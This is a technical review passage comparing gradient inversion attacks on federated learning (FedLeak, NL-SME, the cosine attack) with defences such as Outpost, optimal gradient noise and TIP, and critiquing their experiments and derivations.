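Outpost is fast because it takes the variance of weights already in memory, sorts gradient entries the client has already computed, and leaves nearly three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 steps unperturbed.

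The accuracy results are harder to interpret because Outpost adds much less noise than the defence that reduced accuracy most. That defence was uniform Laplace noise with a variance of 0.1, which Wang and colleagues label differential privacy. With it, the model reached only 91.5% of its undefended accuracy on EMNIST and 83.1% on CIFAR-10. Even with weights spread between −0.5 and 0.5, Outpost's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.067 on 40% of the entries, so its total variance is about 56 times smaller. Any defence that added so little noise would probably reduce accuracy less, wherever it put the noise. An experiment would have to give both defences the same total noise to show that placement helps.

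Wang and colleagues also adapt a proof that federated averaging converges. Like the proof for Soteria, it assumes a strongly convex loss. It underestimates the noise because it counts the variance $(0.8\,r_l)^2$ once per layer. The expected squared length of the noise vector is the variance times the number of entries that receive noise, so with 10,000 such entries in a layer, the correct term is 10,000 times larger. The proof also omits the error from pruning.

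### Protection tests with unusually wide weights

For the protection tests, the team made the attacker's job as easy as possible. A single client took part, the attack came in the first round, and the network started with the wide weights. The attacker tried ten different random starting images, and the team reported the result that was worst for the defence. Wang and colleagues give these SSIM scores for the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues, where lower means better protection:

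| Client's data | No defence | Pruning 80% | Laplace noise | Soteria | GradDefense | Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 1 image | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| EMNIST, 2 images in 2 steps | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 image | 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 images in 1 step | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

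Outpost scored low in every row. Its weakest result was against the older attack of Zhu and colleagues on a single EMNIST image, where it scored 0.13 and GradDefense scored 0.01. In two of the four rows above, pruning alone scored slightly better than Outpost, so those rows are no evidence that the noise helped. The noise helped most clearly on a single EMNIST image, where pruning alone scored 0.32.

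Neither attack accounted for the defence. Outpost combines pruning with noise, and Balunović and colleagues found in their tests that this combination was less safe than it looked, so Outpost's scores may be too favourable.

The wide weights are a larger problem, because their spread determines how much noise Outpost adds. Weights spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$ have variance $a^2/3$, which is 0.083 for $a = 0.5$. PyTorch's default for a layer with $n$ inputs is $a = 1/\sqrt{n}$, so the variance is $1/(3n)$, or 0.0011 for 300 inputs. The standard deviation of Outpost's noise then falls from 0.067 to about 0.0009, a factor of 75. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, the factor would be 250.

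The starting weights of the accuracy runs therefore matter, but Wang and colleagues don't give them. They mention the wide weights only for the protection tests. Plato's *Gradient Leakage in Production Federated Learning*, which documents the team's code, lists the wide start as an on/off option but doesn't record which setting the accuracy runs used. The default seems more likely, because the team describes those runs as production settings and calls the setting of the protection tests "completely unrealistic". If so, the small accuracy losses were measured with far weaker noise than the noise that hid the images, and pruning may account for most of the loss.

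The schedule creates another mismatch between the protection tests and the accuracy runs. Outpost always alters the client's first step, and in the protection tests the client took only one or two steps. In the CIFAR-10 accuracy runs, Outpost altered only about 27% of the steps. No experiment measured both the protection and the loss of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues answer the point about weights by arguing that default weights also leak less. When they ran the attack of Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images, the reconstructions were noisy with default weights and hardly recognisable with a trained network. On this view, Outpost adds less noise because there is less leakage to prevent. This is plausible, but none of the LeNet tests checked whether leakage falls as fast as the noise does.

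A test on ResNet-18, a deeper network that the team had already trained, provides better support. With the same settings as before, Outpost reduced the quality of reconstructions from batches of one and eight images, while pruning alone was the least effective defence. However, the team shows only pictures for this test, without scores, and reconstructions from trained ResNets revealed little even without a defence.

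The spread of the weights also may not track leakage as training goes on. If a layer's weights spread out as the model learns, Outpost will add more noise later in training, when the team says LeNet's gradients reveal less.

### The argument that real settings defeat the attacks

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier experiments removed obstacles that attackers face even without a defence. Real clients send updates from many steps. They often use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and learning rates that change during training. To simulate this training, an attacker needs to know the settings, the number of images and preferably their labels. In the undefended EMNIST tests, going from one image to two in two steps reduced the cosine attack's score from 1.00 to 0.70. The attack recovered only one image from a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images.

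Wang and colleagues also found an error in the published code for the cosine attack. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and variance. The network calculates these statistics from the current batch during training, but uses averages stored from earlier batches in evaluation mode. The code put the client's network in evaluation mode, which a client would not use while training. In an untrained network, the stored values leave the features unchanged, so the error effectively switched batch normalisation off. After the team corrected it, the attack recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNets in any federated averaging setup they tried.

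The choice of mode made little difference with trained ResNets, and some information leaked. One reconstruction showed a red, round object, and a few from a batch of eight showed something recognisable, such as a four-legged animal and a cup or jar. So in the correct mode, trained ResNets leaked more than untrained ones, whereas LeNet leaked less after training.

More local training did not always improve privacy. When a client made several passes over the same batch, the update from the largest ResNet seemed to reveal more about the data. Vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, resisted the cosine attack better than LeNet or the ResNets, even with a single image.

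A dishonest server can overcome some of these obstacles. In the "fishing" attack, it changes the model's weights to magnify the gradient from one class of images. Wang and colleagues found that this worked very well on a trained ResNet-18 with a batch of 128 when only one image belonged to the chosen class. With two images in the class, the attack recovered only some of their features. The attack works only if the client takes a single step, and the team reports that Outpost protected sufficiently against it.

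### A stronger attack on medical images

Fan and colleagues agree that older attacks fail in realistic settings, but they attribute this to poor searching. Many researchers had assumed that quite different images could produce nearly the same gradient, which would leave an attacker unable to tell them apart. To check this, the team ran an older attack on a small network, and it stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the target. Adding random noise of 16 brightness levels out of 255 to every pixel of the true image changed the gradient by less than 0.1, so the attack had stopped well short of the right answer.

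Their own attack, FedLeak, makes two changes to the search. It compares only the half of the gradient entries that are largest for the dummy image. Before each step, it also computes the direction at a point slightly ahead and blends it with the current one, which shortens the step when it would overshoot. On CIFAR-10 images in batches of 32, matching half the entries gave a PSNR of 21.3 decibels, compared with 15.1 for matching them all.

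The team based its test conditions on published applications and the examples that come with federated learning software. Typical batches contained 16 to 64 images, and clients usually took either one step or one pass over their data. Fan and colleagues cite a review of 89 medical studies, which found that 45 started from random weights and only seven from pre-trained ones. Wang and colleagues had said that pre-trained models were more common in production. Medical research may not be typical of commercial systems, but it is one of the fields where leaks matter most.

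In the harder tests, 100 clients each held 200 microscope images of lung and colon tissue. They trained a ten-layer ResNet that started from weights pre-trained on everyday photographs. The attacker had to infer the labels and did not know the clients' batch normalisation statistics. With batches of 16, one pass over the data took about 12 steps. These are the PSNR scores in decibels, where higher means a better reconstruction:

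| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLeak | 18.40 | 16.74 | 15.57 | 14.34 | 13.55 |
| Cosine attack | 8.82 | 8.44 | 8.53 | 8.28 | 8.59 |

Three volunteers also compared reconstructions with the originals after 12 steps. They found a strong overlap in content for 20.4% of FedLeak's images, against 0.35% for an earlier attack that relied on knowing what kind of data the clients had. At FedLeak's rate, a hospital with 200 images would expose about 40 of them.

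The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The clients' learning rate was 0.0001, a hundredth of what Wang and colleagues used, so the weights probably moved very little in 12 steps and the update stayed close to a simple gradient. Fan and colleagues also scored each original against whichever reconstruction resembled it most. This can raise scores when the images look alike, as tissue samples often do, although the older attacks had the same advantage and still scored poorly.

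FedLeak depended on access to an individual client's update. When the server had access only to the sum of two clients' updates, the reconstructions became much worse, and with three clients the attack failed. But in Fan and colleagues' test, the cryptography needed to hide individual updates took each client about 702 seconds per round, compared with 2.6 seconds for local training.

Fan and colleagues then tested FedLeak against several defences, including Outpost, Soteria and Gaussian noise. None reduced the quality of the reconstructions without also reducing the model's accuracy. They consider an image with a PSNR below 10 to reveal nothing useful. With one local step, quantisation (rounding gradient entries to a few possible values) lowered the PSNR below 10 but left the model only 10% accurate. With 12 steps, lowering the PSNR to 10 reduced accuracy to about 50%, compared with 85% without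 a defence.

The team tested Outpost with 10% to 90% of gradient entries pruned. FedLeak concentrates on large entries, which pruning leaves in place. A pre-trained network also tends to have weights with a narrow spread, so Outpost probably added little noise in this test. Both would help explain why Outpost did not easily avoid the trade-off.

### Reconstructing images from hundreds of steps

Twelve steps is still far fewer than the 80 that a CIFAR-10 client took in Outpost's accuracy runs. In *NL-SME*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked updates from up to 250 steps. Simulating so much training is slow, and the attacker doesn't know which images were in each batch. An earlier method, SME, avoids the simulation by treating the whole update as a single gradient, computed at some point on the straight line between the client's starting weights $w_0$ and final weights $w_T$. The attacker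 searches for that point and the images at the same time.

Training rarely follows a straight line, though. NL-SME lets the point move off the line by a distance $q$, with a penalty for moving far, and averages the gradients at two places on either side of it:

$$\hat{w} = (1-t)\,w_0 + t\,w_T + q, \qquad G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[g(\hat{w} + hv) + g(\hat{w} - hv)\right]$$

Here $v = w_T - w_0$, and $g$ is the gradient that the dummy images produce. The attacker adjusts the images together with $t$, $q$ and the spacing $h$ until $G$ points in the same direction as the client's update. Each iteration of the attack takes two gradient calculations, however many steps the client took.

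In the CIFAR-100 tests the client had 50 images in batches of ten and a learning rate of 0.004. The average PSNR scores, in decibels, were:

| Local steps | Cosine attack | FedLeak | SME | NL-SME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.87 | 14.38 | 21.53 | 26.12 |
| 250 | 12.01 | 11.72 | 18.18 | 23.94 |

An attack took about 25 seconds on one graphics card. Reconstructions improved as the number of steps rose to 25 and got worse beyond that, so more steps did not always protect the client.

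These results undermine the idea that many local steps are enough protection on their own, but Xia and colleagues kept several other conditions that Wang and colleagues consider unrealistic. The attacker knew the labels and the exact training settings. The client used no momentum, and its network was small, untrained and in evaluation mode. In a separate test, all the attacks produced poorer reconstructions as the network became better trained. NL-SME has therefore overcome one of the obstacles on the list, while FedLeak worked with pre-trained weights and unknown labels but over far fewer steps.

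Xia and colleagues tested pruning and noise separately on another set of handwritten characters, but did not test Outpost. After 100 steps without a defence, NL-SME scored 24.2 decibels. Pruning 90% of the gradient at every local step reduced this only to 23.0. In the noise tests, the client clipped each example's gradient to a length of 1 and added Gaussian noise at every step. NL-SME scored 23.5 decibels when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0005, 19.0 at 0.005 and 15.6 at 0.05.

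For a layer with 300 inputs, Outpost's noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.0009 with default weights, close to the level that barely affected NL-SME. With the wide weights used in the protection tests, it would be 0.067, higher than any level Xia and colleagues tried. The comparison is approximate because the networks and their gradient sizes differ, and because Outpost combines noise with pruning but leaves most of the steps in a long run unaltered.

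## Optimal gradient noise: deriving how much noise each component should get

Outpost sets its noise using a rule of thumb based on the spread of the weights. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (Chen, Gürsoy and Lei, 2024) instead derives the noise for each gradient component from how much the component reveals about the input and how much noise on it disturbs training. The resulting noise variance is proportional to the component's input sensitivity divided by the size of its gradient, so a component that responds strongly to the image but contributes little to learning gets the most noise.

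### A floor on the attacker's error

Chen and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold for any existing or future attack. They started from the Cramér-Rao bound, a statistical limit on how precisely anyone can estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. Here the unknown quantity is the private image, and the measurements are the noisy gradient components.

The limit depends on Fisher information about the image, whereas Outpost used Fisher information about the model's parameters. Suppose a component changes by 0.5 when a pixel changes by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The component's information about the pixel is the squared slope divided by the noise variance, $0.25/0.0025 = 100$. The mean squared error in estimating the pixel is then at least 1/100, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 0.1. Information from components with independent noise adds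 up. In the hundred-neuron example with uniform noise, the strong neuron contributes 100 and the other 99 contribute 4 in total.

The plain bound covers only unbiased attackers, whose guesses are right on average over the noise. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) proves this kind of lower bound for a regression method. Real attackers have no reason to be unbiased. If strong noise reduces the information to 0.25, the plain bound puts the squared error at 4 or more. But on a scale of 0 to 1, an attacker who always guesses mid-grey is off by at most 0.5, so the squared error is at most 0.25. *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (2026) also notes that estimators that respect known limits on the data can beat the plain bound.

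The Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound also covers biased attackers. It averages over all the images a client might hold and adds the attacker's prior information to the information from the gradient. If a pixel's brightness follows a bell curve with variance 0.04, the prior information is $1/0.04 = 25$. If the gradient adds 0.25, the total is 25.25 and the floor on the attacker's mean squared error is about 0.04, which an attacker can nearly reach by guessing the average brightness. If the gradient adds 100, the floor drops to 0.008.

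For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values and any reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr} J_F(x)] + n\,\lambda_{\max}(J_P)} .$$

$\operatorname{tr} J_F$ is the gradient's information summed over all the pixels. $J_P$ holds the prior information, and its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the information in the direction the attacker knows best. The proof uses the word "smallest" for this eigenvalue, but the inequality requires the largest, as Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*. A defence cannot change what the attacker already knows, so the client raises the lower bound by reducing the gradient's information. Let $a_i$ be the mean squared input sensitivity of component $i$ and $v_i$ its noise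 variance. If the noise is independent across components, the information the client must minimise is $\sum_i a_i/v_i$.

### What noise costs in training

More noise always raises the lower bound on reconstruction error, so the rule must also account for how noise affects training. Chen and colleagues consider a single training step and assume that the loss changes linearly over it. Noise then leaves the average drop in loss unchanged, because it is as likely to help as to hurt, but it makes the drop less predictable. If $b_i$ is the mean squared gradient of component $i$, the variance of the drop is proportional to $\sum_i b_i v_i$, so the same amount of noise adds more variance on a component with a larger gradient.

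The derivation omits the curvature of the loss because including it would make infinitely strong noise optimal wherever the loss curves downwards. This omission hides some of the harm noise does. A parameter at its best value has a gradient of zero, so noise on it appears harmless, but moving it in either direction raises the loss. For example, if the loss is $w^2$ and the learning rate is 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the loss from 0 to 0.01 on average in one step.

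### Deriving the rule

The client now has to solve

$$\min_{v} \sum_i \frac{a_i}{v_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i v_i = C,$$

where $C$ is the budget for disturbing training. One more unit of budget buys $1/b_i$ of extra variance on component $i$, and each unit of variance removes $a_i/v_i^2$ of information. At the best allocation, $a_i/(b_i v_i^2)$ must be the same for every component, since otherwise the client could gain by moving budget from one to another. This gives

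$$v_i \propto \sqrt{\frac{a_i}{b_i}} .$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality confirms that no allocation does better:

$$\left(\sum_i \frac{a_i}{v_i}\right)\left(\sum_i b_i v_i\right) \ge \left(\sum_i \sqrt{a_i b_i}\right)^2 .$$

The information therefore cannot fall below $(\sum_i \sqrt{a_i b_i})^2/C$, and the rule reaches exactly that value. Uniform noise with the same budget leaves $(\sum_i a_i)(\sum_i b_i)/C$. The following calculations compare the two for a gradient with only two components:

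| Squared sensitivities $a$ | Squared gradients $b$ | Budget | Information left by uniform noise | Information left by optimal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 101 | 60.5 |
| (100, 1) | (100, 1) | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| (1, 100) | (100, 1) | 101 | 101 | 4.0 |

In the top row, uniform noise gives each component a variance of 1, and the components reveal 101 in total. The optimal variances, 1.82 and 0.18, reduce the total to 60.5, with 55 from the first component and 5.5 from the second. Variances proportional to $a$ itself, 1.98 and 0.02, bring the total back to 101.

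In the middle row, $a$ is proportional to $b$, so the ratio $a_i/b_i$ is the same for every component. The optimal noise is therefore uniform, and targeting has no benefit. The bottom row is the most favourable case for targeting, because the component that reveals the most matters least for training.

The hundred-neuron example resembles the middle row. Every neuron receives the same pixel $x$, so a neuron with output error $d$ has a weight gradient of $dx$ and, if $d$ stays fixed, an input sensitivity of $d$. The ratio $a_i/b_i$ is therefore $1/x^2$ for every neuron. Concentrating noise on the strong neuron, which raised the attacker's uncertainty to 0.34, would also make the variance of the drop in loss about 32 times as large. Uniform noise with 12 times the original variance gives the same uncertainty but makes the variance of the drop in loss only 12 times as large. Whether targeting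 helps therefore depends on how one measures the harm noise does to training.

The two quantities can also rise together in real networks, as Fan and colleagues found in the last layer of a small classifier, so the gain there may be modest.

### Estimating input sensitivity

The averages in the rule run over all possible images and are expensive to compute. Chen and colleagues therefore use a local version, based on the image the client is training on:

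$$v_i(x) = \lambda\,\frac{\lVert \nabla_x g_i(x) \rVert}{\lvert g_i(x) \rvert},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. When a gradient entry is zero, this formula calls for infinite noise. The team's algorithm replaces any denominator below 0.000001 with that number, and the paper also suggests capping the noise.

Chen and colleagues estimate the sensitivities by random sampling, because the full table would be far too large to store. The client picks a random direction in pixel space, along which all the pixels change at once, and uses forward differentiation to find how fast each gradient component changes in that direction. For each component, the average of the squared rates over many random directions approaches the squared sensitivity.

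The team estimated squared sensitivities from ten directions, for which the usual formula gives a typical error of $\sqrt{2/10}$, or about 45%. The rule sets the noise variance using the square root of this estimate, so the error in the variance is roughly half as large.

This takes far less computation than Soteria's thousands of backward passes. But if following one direction takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradient calculations, ten directions add about 20 gradient calculations to each training step. Chen and colleagues describe the computation required as a key limitation, and suggest setting one noise level per layer or updating the levels less often.

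The printed algorithm is also inconsistent with the theorem because it squares the sensitivity in the numerator, which the theorem leaves unsquared. In the top row of the table, the squared version would leave 101 units of information, no better than uniform noise.

### Why clipped components get no noise

Chen and colleagues also apply their rule to a variant of DP-SGD that clips each gradient entry separately to the range $[-P, P]$, so entries outside the range move to the nearest bound. In the two-pixel example, clipping with $P = 0.3$ changes the weight gradient from $(0.1, 0.4)$ to $(0.1, 0.3)$ and the bias gradient from $0.5$ to $0.3$.

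The clipped values stay at 0.3 when the image changes slightly, so their input sensitivity is zero and the rule gives them no noise. But Fisher information only measures what small changes reveal, and an observer who sees exactly 0.3 still learns that the true bias gradient was at least 0.3. If the observer also knew the first weight gradient precisely, they could work out that the first pixel is at most 0.33.

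Standard DP-SGD clips by scaling down the whole gradient, so every entry still varies with the image, and removing noise from the largest entries would expose their values. Even if each entry is clipped separately, leaving some without noise is incompatible with differential privacy. If a client sends exactly 0.3 for a noiseless entry with one dataset but a different value with a neighbouring dataset, an observer can tell the two datasets apart with near certainty.

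### Experiments on noise and pruning

The same reasoning gives a rule for pruning. Removing component $i$ reduces training progress by $b_i$ and hides $a_i$ of squared sensitivity, so the client should remove the components with the highest $a_i/b_i$. Chen and colleagues state in their theorem that the client should remove those with the lowest ratio, but their proof supports removing those with the highest. Their description of the experiments doesn't make clear which order they used.

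On MNIST, the team trained a convolutional network with about 120,000 parameters. Four clients held 1,024 images each and contributed 16 to every training step. The attacker ran 2,000 iterations of the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues. Removing 80% of the gradient entries by the new rule protected the images about as well as removing the smallest 90%, and let the model learn faster. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 2.9 million parameters, the new rule at 70% did better than ordinary pruning at 90%.

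The team compared optimal noise with uniform noise, clipping gradients at a threshold of 1 in both cases. On MNIST, the two protected the images about equally well at the same noise scale, but the model learned faster with optimal noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack failed at noise scales above 0.001. At larger scales, optimal noise gave a clear advantage in training and a slight one in protection.

Part of this comparison is misleading because Chen and colleagues define the noise scale as the square root of the sum of the squared variances. At a given scale, uneven noise has a smaller total variance than uniform noise, which could by itself speed up learning. Plots of reconstruction error against training loss avoid this problem, and optimal noise did better there too. However, those plots measure the loss on one batch (64 images for MNIST, eight for CIFAR-10) after only five training steps.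 The experiments did not include test accuracy for a fully trained model.

The team deliberately chose an attack that treats all parameters alike. An attacker who knows the defence would give more weight to the less noisy components. In Balunović and colleagues' framework, the matched attack divides each component's squared mismatch by its noise variance. The attacker could estimate these variances from the current dummy image, since the noise rule is public. Unless the defence is tested against this attack, its measured protection may be too high.

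### Testing defences against several attacks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the choice of attack matters. The team, which included Chen and Lei, ran four attacks against each defence and judged it by whichever reconstructed the images best. The tests used 50 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 trained for one epoch. These are results for batches of eight, where a higher root mean squared error (RMSE) means better protection:

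| Defence | RMSE, cosine attack | RMSE, best of four attacks | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.343 |
| Uniform noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.540 |
| Pruning 90% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.344 |
| Pruning 99% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.725 |

All four defences look about equally good against the cosine attack, but the weaker noise protects much less than 90% pruning against the best attack, although the training loss is almost the same. Liu and colleagues concluded that pruning was the strongest defence they tested.

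That ranking depends on what the server can do. The attack that scored 0.16 requires a malicious server that changes the model, and two of the others require smaller changes to it. An honest-but-curious server could use only the cosine attack, which shows no gap. None of the attacks accounted for pruned entries the way Balunović and colleagues' matched attack did, so pruning may also be weaker than these scores suggest. The study did not include Chen and colleagues' optimal noise.

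Liu and colleagues also derived error floors for two-layer networks. When noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the gradient, the error is at least proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{n/m}$, where $m$ is the number of hidden neurons. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halves the floor, because more components carry information about the same image. Their floor for pruning depends on how much squared input sensitivity the pruning removes, not on how many entries it removes, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' emphasis on $a_i$.

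### The inversion influence function

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, had already used input sensitivity to predict leakage. They imagined a perfect attacker, who recovers the image exactly when there is no noise, and asked how far the reconstruction moves when the client adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to the gradient. Their answer, the inversion influence function, is

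$$\mathcal{I}(\delta; x) = \lVert (JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1} J\,\delta \rVert ,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian with one row per pixel value and one column per gradient component. If a component changes ten times as fast as its pixel, a perturbation of 1 moves the reconstructed pixel by only 0.1. If it changes at the same rate as its pixel, the same perturbation moves the pixel by 1.

The team tested this by adding perturbations of equal size in different directions. On MNIST, the reconstruction error was close to the predicted value, one divided by the squared strength of the gradient's response in that direction. Some perturbations left the digits fully readable. On CIFAR-10, the prediction was less accurate but was still a lower bound on the error.

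These results seem to contradict Chen and colleagues' rule, which adds more noise where the response is strong, although the two approaches start from nearly the same mathematics. For uniform noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the influence function predicts an average squared error of $\sigma^2 \operatorname{tr}((JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1})$. Lei, Wang and colleagues, in *Theoretical Bounds of Data Reconstruction Error and Induced Optimal Defenses*, give the same expression for the Cramér-Rao lower bound. Chen and colleagues replaced this exact bound with a simpler, looser one that depends only on total information, then maximised that bound.

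The difference can reverse the result. Take the top row of the allocation table, and suppose that each component reveals a different pixel and the attacker has no prior knowledge:

| Noise | Typical error, exposed pixel | Typical error, hidden pixel | Exact floor | Simplified floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.040 |
| Optimal | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.066 |

The optimal noise raises the simplified floor by two-thirds but cuts the exact floor by four-fifths. It protects the exposed pixel slightly better but the hidden one much less. That may still be sensible, since a reconstruction is most damaging where it is clear, and a large total error can come entirely from pixels that were already unreadable. If both components reveal the same pixel, the optimal noise also raises the exact floor, from 0.0099 to 0.0165.

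Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their floor is not tight. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues adapted it to gradients that a client partly encrypts, replacing each sensitivity with the largest one, which makes the floor looser still. For MobileNetV3 (1.6 million parameters) and ResNet-18 (11.2 million), the floor stayed low until the client had encrypted about 90% of the gradient. A floor close to zero cannot show that a large network is safe, even if real attacks fail. A different bound can also lead to a different rule. In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, the best components to protect are those with the largest product of gradient and parameter value.

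A client can use the influence function to check a particular noisy gradient before sending it. A lower bound that takes less computation, $\lVert J\delta \rVert / \lambda_{\max}(JJ^{\mathsf T})$, also tracked how closely reconstructions matched the originals for a 152-layer image network and for the language models BERT and GPT-2. But the theory assumes small perturbations, and Zhang and colleagues caution that it becomes less accurate when the loss surface is very irregular.

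They also found that the same noise protected some images and some digits much less than average, even on a well-trained network. Chen and colleagues' lower bound has the same limitation. It applies to the average error over a distribution of images, so it does not guarantee protection for a client holding an unusually exposed image.

### When the noise pattern reveals the image

Another problem with the local rule is that its noise levels depend on the private image. Chen and colleagues' bound treats these variances as fixed, so it doesn't account for what an observer can learn from them.

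In the earlier example, a hundred neurons all receive one pixel $x$. If their output errors stay fixed, the local rule gives every neuron a noise variance of $\lambda/x$. If the noise is also strong enough to swamp the gradient, an attacker who knows $\lambda$ can estimate $\lambda/x$ to within about 14% from the spread of the hundred values. The attacker then knows a pixel of 0.5 to within about 0.07, or about 0.016 with 2,000 neurons. Increasing $\lambda$ does not hide the pixel any better, because the relative error of the estimate stays the same.

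This is a calculation from the published formula, and no experiment has tested it as an attack. In the networks that Chen and colleagues used, the fully connected layers receive features rather than pixels, and averaging over a batch would blur the result. The global version of the rule avoids the problem if its averages come from public data, because the pattern then contains nothing about the client's images.

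Even then, the rule does not provide a DP guarantee by itself, since uneven noise needs its own privacy accounting. Liu and colleagues argue that DP is a stricter requirement than protection against reconstruction. Their example is a linear network with a squared loss, where the gradient reveals only a sum of the images. An attacker without prior knowledge cannot separate the images, even though no DP guarantee holds. But an attacker who already knows all but one of the images could subtract them to isolate the last, and DP is designed to protect against that too.

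*PAC Privacy* (2022) offers a formal guarantee that falls between these two positions. It limits the mutual information between the data and the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. This limits the average success rate of every possible attack over a stated distribution of data. In one example, an attacker tries to identify which of 100 equally likely values a record has. Guessing alone would succeed 1% of the time. With a mutual information of 1, the attacker's success rate is at most 36%.

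The noise rule makes the noise variance in each direction proportional to the square root of the output's variance, which is measured by running the computation on many simulated datasets. If the output variances are 100 and 1, noise variances of 110 and 11 keep the mutual information at or below one-half. Uniform noise needs a variance of 101 in both directions to meet the same limit, for a total of 202 instead of 121.

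To use this method, a federated client would need a realistic source of simulated data that covers every round of training. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the privacy budget can grow with the square of the number of releases. The alternative is to set the noise at each step for the worst possible input, which gives up the noise reduction from adapting to the data.

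## TIP and the shadow-model defence: noise guided by interpretability maps

Measuring how every gradient component responds to the image takes a lot of computation. Some defences instead use a less demanding measurement from interpretability research, the study of what networks base their predictions on. TIP (Targeted Interpretable Perturbation), which Wang and Su proposed in February 2026, adds noise to the parts of the network that matter most to the prediction. A 2025 defence for medical images adds noise to the images themselves, with less in the areas that matter most to the prediction.

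### How Grad-CAM scores a channel

The weights that a convolutional layer applies across the picture form small filters, called kernels. Each kernel produces a channel, a map of how strongly each position matches the kernel's pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted to show which parts of a picture lead a network to a label such as "dog". Their method measures how the score $y^c$ for class $c$ responds to channel $A^k$ at each position, then averages over all $Z$ positions:

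$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map of the regions that support the label is the sum of the channels, each weighted by its score $\alpha_k^c$, with negative totals set to zero. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image, compared with thousands of backward passes for Soteria.

### How TIP adds noise

A client using TIP trains on its own data without adding noise. It then takes one sample image from each class, scores the channels in every convolutional layer with Grad-CAM, and selects the top 10% in each layer.

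The kernel for each selected channel is a stack of small grids of weights, usually 3 by 3. The client applies a Fourier transform to each grid, which turns its nine weights into nine coefficients. One describes the grid's average, and the others describe how the weights vary across it. The client adds Gaussian noise to the high-frequency coefficients, transforms the grid back and uploads the model. Wang and Su expect this to destroy the fine detail an attacker needs while preserving the coarser information the model depends on.

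The noise strength is the value from the standard DP formula divided by the number of perturbed layers. Wang and Su set $\varepsilon$ to 5 for each client in each round, but this does not provide a DP guarantee because most channels receive no noise.

TIP perturbs the uploaded parameters once per round, whereas DP-SGD and Outpost perturb gradients during training. This makes it easier to hide an update without ruining the model. Suppose a weight is 0.05, local training changes it by 0.00001, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005. The noise is a tenth of the weight but 500 times the change an attacker wants to see.

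### The frequency mask

The printed algorithm adds noise to the coefficient at position $(u, v)$ of an $H$ by $W$ grid if

$$(u - H/2)^2 + (v - W/2)^2 \ge R^2, \qquad R = 0.5.$$

For a 3 by 3 grid, the positions run from 0 to 2 and the centre is at $(1.5, 1.5)$. Even the closest coefficients are at a squared distance of 0.5 from the centre, above the threshold of 0.25, so all nine receive noise. If the software rounds 1.5 down to 1, only the middle coefficient receives no noise. That coefficient is the grid's average only if the software has first moved the average to the middle, and the printed algorithm omits this step.

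Gaussian noise added to all nine coefficients becomes ordinary Gaussian noise on the nine weights after the inverse transform. Leaving one coefficient noise-free reduces the noise variance by about a ninth. At this radius, TIP is therefore almost the same as adding plain noise to the selected kernels, and the frequency step can contribute little to its performance.

The idea might work with a larger radius. Each entry in a kernel's gradient comes from multiplying the layer's output errors by a slightly shifted copy of the layer's input. The average of the entries therefore depends on a blurred version of the input, while the other coefficients depend on differences between neighbouring positions. Adding noise only to those other coefficients would hide edges but leave the blurred version exposed.

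### TIP's results

Wang and Su trained a ResNet-18 with 100 clients for 1,000 rounds. Ten clients took part in each round and made two passes over their data in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.001. For the attacks, they reduced the batch size to one and used no momentum or learning-rate schedule, which favours the attacker.

They compared TIP with uniform noise and with AGP, a defence from *Towards Adaptive Privacy Protection for Interpretable Federated Learning* (2024). AGP places noise in the opposite way to TIP, on channels that have little effect on the heat map. The attacks were the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues and GIFD, which searches inside a pre-trained image generator so that its results look like real pictures. These are the PSNR scores in decibels, where lower means better protection:

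| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Uniform noise | AGP | TIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cosine | 14.58 | 9.18 | 9.54 | 9.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | GIFD | 20.4 | 10.33 | 10.3 | 11.15 |
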